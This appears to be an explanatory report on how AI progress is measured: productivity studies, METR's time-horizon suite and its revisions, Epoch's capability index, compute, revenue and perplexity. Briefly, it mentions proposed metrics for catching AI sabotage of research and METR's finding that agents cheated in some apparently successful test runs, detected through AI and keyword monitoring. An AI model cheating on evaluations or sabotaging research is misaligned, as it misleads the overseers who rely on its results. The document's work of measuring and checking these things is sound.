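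The two studies of programmers also differ on why gains grow over time. He and colleagues link the growth to how much each developer had already used AI, and found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after a new model came out. But few developers at the company still worked without AI by then, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and found that their gains were stable for months and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models are the main cause of the growth.

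### Time savings inferred from conversations

Records of how people use AI can also show which tasks they give it. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its chat conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it. Claude's estimates imply that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

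Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. METR reports a 17% gain in output, which is the matching tasks' 11% share of work multiplied by the logarithm of the fivefold speedup (0.11 × ln 5). Spread over ten years, this gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if everyone adopted AI and the AI didn't improve.

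The time estimates are uncertain but somewhat informative. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. A larger problem is that a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent checking or correcting the answer. Anthropic's next study, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, accounted for how often Claude fails at a task. The Decoder reports that this cut the productivity forecast roughly in half.

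METR doubts that the speedup on these requests applies to whole categories of work, and the error can be hard to see when people switch tasks within a category. Suppose a translator used to spend ten hours a week on contracts, which AI doesn't speed up. The translator now spends eight hours on contracts and two on rough translations of news articles, which AI makes five times faster. Translation still takes ten hours a week, so the category looks unchanged, and the method would treat all ten hours as five times as productive. The true gain is the value of the news translations minus the value of two hours of contract work.

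METR points out that with enough switching of this kind, a speedup of any size on the observed tasks could come with almost no gain in value. Finer categories would reduce the error but not remove it, since even "translating a contract" covers easy and hard contracts.

### Which records survive a change in the work

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that AI companies could track. Three of them concern safety and not speed: tests of whether a company would catch an AI that tried to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and a count of real sabotage attempts. The other 11 differ in how well they would hold up as the work changes:

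| Metric | Comparability when the work changes |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Poor: models reach the top of old tests, and each new test starts a new series |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Poor: participants and tasks differ from year to year |
| Staff surveys | Poor: people leave out jobs they no longer think of as theirs |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Fair, if the definition of a defect and the effort spent looking stay the same |
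| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Fair: some decisions recur, such as whether to start a large training run |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Fair: new kinds of action need new entries |
| Researchers' time by activity | Good: the hours in a week are fixed, though the categories need updating |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Good for the number, but it may rise or fall as automation grows |
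| Compute by activity | Good, in chip-hours adjusted for faster chips |
| Compute's share of research spending | Good, but it also moves with wages and chip prices |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Good, as long as the test still matters |

The ratings in the right-hand column are judgements, based partly on the limitations that Chan and colleagues list. The metrics that stay most reliable as the work changes use units that apply to any kind of work, such as hours, money or chips. Most of these metrics measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes.

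A fixed test can still be useful for a while. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude tries to make the same piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Because the task never changed, the models can be compared fairly, but Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The result also doesn't show how much of a researcher's current work resembles the test.

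Records of researchers' time would add the most to what Anthropic has already published. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If coding still took half of the week, then by Kwa's equation the elasticity would be about 1 and the coding speedup would be eightfold. If it took 17%, the elasticity would be 0.5. These estimates would depend on what counts as coding. Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time writing code and 40% instructing agents and checking their output. The elasticity would be about 0.4 if only the writing counted as coding, and 1 if all of it did. A company would need to keep the detailed categories so that it could regroup them in the same way for every year.

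Compute's share of spending is easy to report but hard to interpret. It rises when AI agents replace staff, but also when a company buys more chips for larger training runs. The breakdown by activity is meant to separate these two uses of compute, which would help. The number of researchers is also hard to interpret, because a company may hire more people while AI makes each of them more productive.

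The compute needed for a fixed level of performance comes closest to measuring research progress itself. If this year's methods reach a given score with half the compute that last year's needed, efficiency has doubled, regardless of which tasks researchers did to achieve it. The measure can't separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or experiments. It also covers only performance that models have already reached, so the compute needed to score 50% can fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

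## Task length as a yardstick: METR's time horizon

METR tracks growth in AI capabilities using the **time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of this trend became one of the most widely shared in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI.

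### From timed tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
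3. Each model attempts every task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, which METR plots against the model's release date.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

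Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose two people finish a task, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times, √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes. A model then succeeds in eight of ten attempts at 15-minute tasks, five of ten at one-hour tasks, and two of ten at four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1, and 1 to 4, so they halve each time the task length doubles. At that rate, a model with a 50% horizon of h completes tasks of length t with probability h/(h + t). If a model released eight months later succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled twice, or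 once every four months.

Even among tasks of the same length, a model's success depends heavily on the particular task, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every attempt has an even chance of success. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

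### One unit for questions and projects

Models reach the top score on most tests, but the time horizon can keep measuring progress because a ten-second question and a ten-hour project can both be measured by how long they take a person. Researchers can add a task that nobody had thought of in 2019 as soon as someone has timed it. Nordhaus dealt with the change from oil lamps to electric bulbs in a similar way, by measuring the price of light instead of the price of lamps.

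This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On METR's tasks, how long a task takes people predicts well whether AI will succeed. METR thinks this is because agents struggle more with stringing together many actions than with the skills needed for each one.

But difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating each task's difficulty from which models could do it. For tasks that take between two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for this flat stretch moved some models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

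They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure models' relative ability more accurately than it measures their time horizons in hours.

The unit is an hour of human work without AI, which is a problem because people increasingly don't work that way. METR's definition of a task removes one source of absurd numbers by counting only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, the example team's check of its training data, which would have taken people 40,000 hours, would count as a short task repeated many times.

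A large program that people commission only because agents can write it is different, because its parts depend on each other. To find out how long it takes people, METR would have to pay some to write it by hand. METR's tasks typically have about four human attempts each. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its early 2025 trial, four people working 160 hours each on one task would cost $96,000, and some might fail. People may also get slower at such work as they lose practice. If they came to need 1.5 times as long for tasks added in future, a model's horizon on those tasks would grow by the same factor, even if the model had not improved.

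### Changing the basket in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53 that had problems such as confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model cheat. METR also switched to new software for running the tests, which changed the results only slightly.

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
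| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grew 34-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 on the original tasks and 89-fold on the new ones, even though the models were the same. The size of the measured improvement depends on the choice of tasks, just as measured growth in American GDP depends on which year's prices are used.

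The doubling time since 2019 combines estimates from two task suites, because METR didn't run its oldest models on the new one. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the original estimates and joined them to the new ones. When price statisticians change baskets, they usually measure one period with both and rescale one series to match the other. METR didn't rescale, because both series are already measured in the time tasks take humans.

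Rescaling would have changed the result slightly. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR tested on both suites fell by 35% and 57%, so the new estimates average about half the old ones. If the three older models' horizons also halved, growth since 2019 would include nearly one more doubling, which would shorten the average doubling time over almost seven years from 196 days to roughly 183. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to models as weak as GPT-2.

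The unchanged 196-day figure is therefore weaker evidence of a steady trend than it looks. Lowering GPT-4's time horizon and raising those of the newest models bends the line upwards but barely changes its average slope. METR reports that a straight line fits the hybrid series slightly less well than the original. The 196-day figure also covers the whole period, including the fast recent years, so the 131 days should be compared with the pace of the earlier years alone.

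METR's broad findings stayed the same after a moderate change of tasks. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, and both suites show rapid growth. But 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks come from the original, so some agreement is guaranteed. METR points out that its intervals describe how much results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

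METR also acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". A commentary called *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but warned that this might be an artefact of the tasks. The tasks cover coding, which AI companies have concentrated on. Both versions have this focus, so comparing them can't show how much it affects the trend.

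### Running out of long tasks

Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five that take 16 hours each. With the slope from the earlier example, a model that completes three of the five has an estimated horizon of 24 hours, and completing one more raises the estimate to 64 hours.

METR's measurements reached this range early in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with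 this suite. On the recent trend, a 16-hour horizon could double within a few months, so the suite had little room left to measure the next models.

Adding longer tasks also makes METR rely more on estimates of how long people take. METR has no valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, including 26 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, so it uses an expert's estimate or similar evidence for these. This affects the newest models most, because their horizons depend on the long tasks, while the oldest models' horizons depend mainly on short tasks that people have actually done.

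*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in human task times affect models' time horizons. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in the lengths widened the intervals on the horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out the times of people who failed a task, who may have given up because it was long. Including those times raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

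None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is expected, since multiplying every task's length by the same number raises all the horizons without changing how fast they grow. An error that varies with task length is more serious. Suppose the measured horizon grows from four minutes to four hours in 30 months, doubling every 5.1 months. If the people who did the four-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the four-minute tasks, the later horizon would be eight hours at the slower group's pace, and the doubling time would be 4.3 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

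METR found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. It uses AI and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, so a longer suite needs more human checking as well as more human timing.

### The update of November 2026

METR added no new models to its chart after Mythos Preview until an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

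Two of the judgement tasks are close to what AI researchers do. In the first, models designed new tests of AI, and METR researchers scored the results and found none clearly useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what AI benchmarks show, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

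These results fit METR's findings from earlier in the year. According to its June report, agents could already complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. In one test, MirrorCode, agents recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The agents did much worse when they had to make strategic judgements or anticipate an opponent.

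Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is one likely reason for the gap. It works best on tasks where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, which are also the tasks an automatic test can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

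The split is a problem for a scale based on human time. Rebuilding a large program takes a person weeks, while grading an argument takes less time. If models can rebuild the program but can't match people at grading the argument, length alone no longer ranks tasks by difficulty.

An open-ended task may have no definite length, because the time it takes depends on the standard the evaluator sets for success. One researcher might design an adequate test in a day, and another might spend two weeks on a much better one. An evaluator could instead fix the time and compare quality, for instance by asking experts to choose between a model's design and one a person made in eight hours. The result would depend on the experts, whose standards may rise as they see better work. It also wouldn't produce a task length to plot on the existing time-horizon chart.

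### How far the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program checks the results. METR largely accepts the criticism that most jobs are different, because they involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that nobody has fully specified. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or outside contractor two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

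In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are far longer than the horizons agents achieve in real work. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's capability index with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks agents complete in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the companies' own figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

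This is strong evidence that a horizon of 26.7 hours doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a job of that length and expect it back finished. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the 26.7 hours comes from another index rather than from running METR's tasks.

Naam also responds to an objection about impossible tasks, which can greatly lower an 80% horizon. With the slope used earlier, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of a company's requests are impossible, perhaps because they rest on a mistake or lack essential information. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones, and its 80% horizon falls from a quarter to a sixteenth of what its 50% horizon would be without the impossible requests. If a fifth or more of the requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

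Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A small rise in the share of impossible requests could explain this, though a constant share could not. If the share rose from 15% to 18% while the length of possible tasks that models can do doubled, the measured 80% horizon would fall by a fifth. People give AI harder work as it improves, so internal records need the same adjustment for a changing mix of tasks as METR's suite does.

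Another common criticism is that the suite is a poor guide to work outside software. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single figure in hours therefore can't describe a model's general ability, even if horizons grow at similar rates across fields.

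In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. METR's follow-up found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer use, such as working across several applications. Of the tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. An agent can fail at a job that people find trivial because it misreads the screen or clicks in the wrong place.

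The focus on software is less of a drawback for AI research than it would be for office work as a whole, because much of AI research is software engineering. But the research also involves choosing a direction, which is not software engineering and may take months to show results.

### A longer horizon and faster research

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work a model can do. It doesn't measure how long the model takes, or how much time a researcher saves by using it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, but a researcher also has to give instructions, check the result and recover from failures.

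Suppose a researcher working without AI splits their hours equally among tasks that take one, four, 16 and 64 hours. Giving a task to an agent and checking the result takes 20% as long as doing the task by hand. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The agent's chance of success is h/(h + t), as before, and the researcher uses it only on tasks where doing so saves time on average.

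| Agent's 50% time horizon | Old-task uplift |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.3x |
| 16 hours | 1.7x |
| 64 hours | 2.5x |
| 256 hours | 3.7x |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next, which takes about nine months if it doubles every 131 days. From the first row to the last, the horizon grows 64-fold, while the uplift grows not quite threefold. However long the horizon becomes, the uplift can't exceed 5x unless instructing and checking take less than 20% of the time. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.5x makes the laboratory's research only about 1.7 times as fast.

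The figures depend on the assumptions, above all the mix of task lengths and how much effort checking takes. A researcher who takes on new kinds of work could gain more value than the table shows, and one whose work is mostly judgement could gain less. Calculating the uplift from the horizon requires knowing these things about the researcher's job.

A shorter doubling time is better evidence of acceleration, at least on tasks like METR's, but it doesn't identify the cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback from AI to AI research into three steps. More capable models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. The last step alone can speed up progress if the same effort starts to yield more, and Davidson thinks reinforcement learning caused some of the recent acceleration this way.

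The scale could also make research appear to speed up when it hasn't, because each doubling of the time horizon may not take the same amount of research. Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, since an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes for a week may be able to carry on for another. Suppose a laboratory does research at a constant pace, and each doubling takes 10% less research than the one before. If the first doubling takes 196 days, the fifth takes 129.

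## Capability indices joined from many benchmarks

The time horizon measures AI ability in hours, using one suite of tasks. Most AI tests, or benchmarks, report only a percentage. A benchmark can't distinguish well between models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%, so it separates models only during the short period when their scores fall in between. To get around this, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. If the best scores start rising faster over time, that looks like evidence that AI progress has sped up.

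### How the index joins separate tests

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who applied it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Every model m has a capability, C. Every benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) writes the relation between them as:

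score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

Suppose model X has taken only an old benchmark, model Z only a new one, and model Y both:

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Capability |
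|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | – | 73% | 4 |

We assume for now that both slopes are 1 and set the old benchmark's difficulty to zero, since the zero point is arbitrary. On the S-curve, a score of 27% places a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty and 88% places it two units above, so X is at −1 and Y is at 2. Y scored 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above Y, at 3. Z scored 73% on it, which places Z one unit higher, at 4. The index therefore puts X and Z five units apart, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

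The slopes matter as much as the overlap. If the new benchmark's slope is 2, the same scores put its difficulty at 2.5 and Z at 3, which halves the gap between Y and Z. One shared model isn't enough to determine the slope, so a second model has to take both tests. X would be a poor choice because it would score 1.8% on the new benchmark with a slope of 1 and 0.1% with a slope of 2, which would be hard to tell apart with 100 questions. A model at 1, just below Y, would be better because it would score 12% with a slope of 1 and 5% with a slope of 2.

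Joining benchmarks this way closely resembles chain-linking. Y serves the same purpose as a product on sale in both periods, and neither method can make the link without such an overlap. In both methods, an error in the link also affects later results. If a software fault during the new test had cut Y's score from 27% to 12%, the new benchmark would seem one unit harder, and Z and every later model placed by that benchmark would be rated one unit too high.

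The real index fits all the scores at once, so it is more like the multilateral price indices than a simple chain. A single bad result does less harm where many models have been tested on both benchmarks, but each new batch of results can change the scores of old models. Overlap is also limited. Lewis notes that the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the roughly 50 benchmarks now in the index. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because so few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

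### When new tests measure a different ability

A single capability score works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, though the pattern isn't perfect and the index has to average over the differences. Suppose the index is a simple average over benchmarks, and models gain four units a year in mathematics and one in writing. If half of the benchmarks test mathematics and the other half test writing, the index rises by 2.5 units a year. If new benchmarks then bring mathematics to four fifths of the total, the index rises by 3.4 units a year, or 36% faster, although neither ability is improving faster.

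How much an ability counts in a capability index depends on how many tests people happen to have written for it, and they tend to write tests that can separate the newest models. Price statisticians also have to deal with a changing basket of goods, but they know how much people spend on each good, and benchmarks have no equivalent to those spending shares.

Lewis suspects that this explains part of the best-known result from the index. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster that October. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with six points a year for models of the older kind. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared in 2024,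 and these suit reasoning models. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, which is consistent with the scale having shifted towards what the new models do best.

The time horizon may not be independent confirmation, because METR's suite also joins different kinds of tasks. Its shortest tasks, single software actions, make up about a quarter of the total, and models' raw scores begin to climb faster just where those tasks give way to longer ones. Lewis also notes that altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed *lowers* its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. This happens because one curve has to fit both sets of tasks, and removing the failures on short ones makes it steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

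Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The slopes could have become steeper while the index still placed the models correctly, and older benchmarks may look shallow only because most of the models tested on them were near the top. Epoch also found an acceleration in an index made only of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. The safest reading is that progress on reasoning tasks sped up in 2024, but nobody has shown the same for general ability.

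One check used in price statistics would be to calculate the acceleration twice, once with the older benchmarks and once with the newer ones. Lewis didn't try this, expecting the smaller samples to be too noisy to show a real change in trend. Recent models also score near the maximum on many older benchmarks, and early models score close to zero on many newer ones.

### Why a ranking can't show acceleration

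Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 0, 10, 20 and 40 on one index and 0, 10, 20 and 30 on another. Both indices rank the models identically, but the yearly gain doubles in the final year on the first index and stays constant on the second. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on the distances between scores, which a ranking doesn't determine.

On an interval scale, a step of one unit is the same amount everywhere, so distances between values are meaningful. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

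In ECI, the distances between models come from the assumed S-curve relating capability to score. If three models released a year apart score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, the S-curve places them at equal intervals, which implies steady progress. A straight line would make the gains 23 points and then 15, which implies a slowdown. The data hardly favour either shape. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line, cut off at both ends, accounted for 86.8%.

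Lewis thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the overall results. A more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the index could not separate faster progress in models from a change in the tests. Lewis finds that real benchmarks follow the shape only approximately.

A unit of ECI also has no fixed meaning in terms of scores. One more unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. Even if all the slopes were equal, the unit would describe the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which is not the same as being good at the subject.

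People's impressions don't settle the matter either. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the scores of early models. Lewis answers that the index was never guaranteed to give distances that match impressions.

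The same difficulty explains why charts of ECI and of time horizons look so different. ECI has climbed in fairly straight lines, while the time horizon in hours curves sharply upwards. Epoch uses the logarithm of the time horizon when looking for acceleration, and on that scale it is roughly straight too. The time horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 with Opus 4.6, which is a bigger gain in hours than all the progress before it but only a little over one doubling on a logarithmic scale.

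If an index accelerates abruptly, the jump in pace remains when the scores are rescaled. For example, if an index rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 20, and by 20 points a year from then on, squaring every score changes the pace at the break from 400 a year to 800, which is still a doubling. Any smooth rescaling multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor. But rescaling can create or remove a gradual acceleration. Squaring scores that rise steadily from 10 to 20 to 30 gives 100, 400 and 900, which rise faster over time.

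A sudden break is therefore better evidence than a slow curve, and Ho and colleagues looked for sudden breaks. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But looking for sudden breaks guards only against smooth rescalings. Joining two sets of benchmarks can put a kink in the scale itself, so Lewis's explanation of 2024 remains possible even though the break was abrupt.

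### Computing power as a unit

One way to give the distances meaning is to tie them to a quantity with a natural unit, such as **effective compute**. This is the amount of computing power that a model's training would have needed with a fixed set of older methods, so it grows with better methods as well as with more chips.

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts on this. Lifland and colleagues define ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute:

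ECI = 161 + k × log₁₀(effective compute / its level in August 2026)

They took 161 as the best score at the time and set k so that the index rises by 15 points a year at the current rate of growth. Ho and colleagues estimated that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If training compute also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year, and each tenfold increase would add about 12 points to the index.

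If ten points stood for a tenfold increase in effective compute, yearly scores of 0, 10, 20 and 40 would mean that it grew tenfold in each of the first two years and a hundredfold in the third.

However, the forecasters assumed the straight-line relation rather than discovering it. It is also partly circular, as they acknowledge, because estimating how much compute the old methods would need for "the same capability" already requires a measure of capability. Lewis adds that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

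If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching today's model with five-year-old methods would take nearly 7,800 times as much compute, so nobody will run that experiment. Researchers must instead extrapolate from small models or chain together yearly comparisons, whose errors accumulate.

Outsiders don't even know for certain how much compute companies used. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate it. He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An analyst who had assumed 10²⁷ for such a model would have wrongly attributed a tenfold gain from better methods to bigger training runs. Lifland and colleagues increasingly doubt that a single quantity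 of training compute determines what a model can do.

### Revenue as a market valuation

Revenue can be used to value capability points, roughly as a hedonic index uses buyers' prices to value product features. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the annual revenue of the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a five-point improvement corresponds to about 2.2 times the revenue.

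Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. What customers pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the upgrade is. Its worth to customers is often more useful to know.

But revenue depends on more than capability. Lifland and colleagues mention how companies divide their compute between serving customers and research, and how much profit they make on each request. Customers may also need a year or two to reorganise around a model that was already good enough, so revenue can surge while capability grows steadily. Competition also affects revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* attributes the apparent acceleration in industry revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the industry's pace now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

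The forecasters expect the relation between ECI and revenue to weaken. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, but they put its current growth at five- to sevenfold a year in their central estimate. If ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, the same 15 points will accompany a smaller percentage increase in revenue. That could mean that each point is now worth less, or that the market is becoming saturated.

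Revenue has a more basic gap as a measure of the speed of AI research, because it leaves out models that only a laboratory's own staff can use. Anthropic has published results for three models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. A closer parallel to hedonic pricing would measure how much research teams would pay, at a single date, to use the newest model instead of the previous one.

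### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, before the model learns to follow instructions. The model's **loss** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. **Perplexity** is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

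On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share and published OpenAI's own results (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

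OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

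This measure is attractive because the text stays the same, the unit has an exact definition, and models are far from the end of the scale. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

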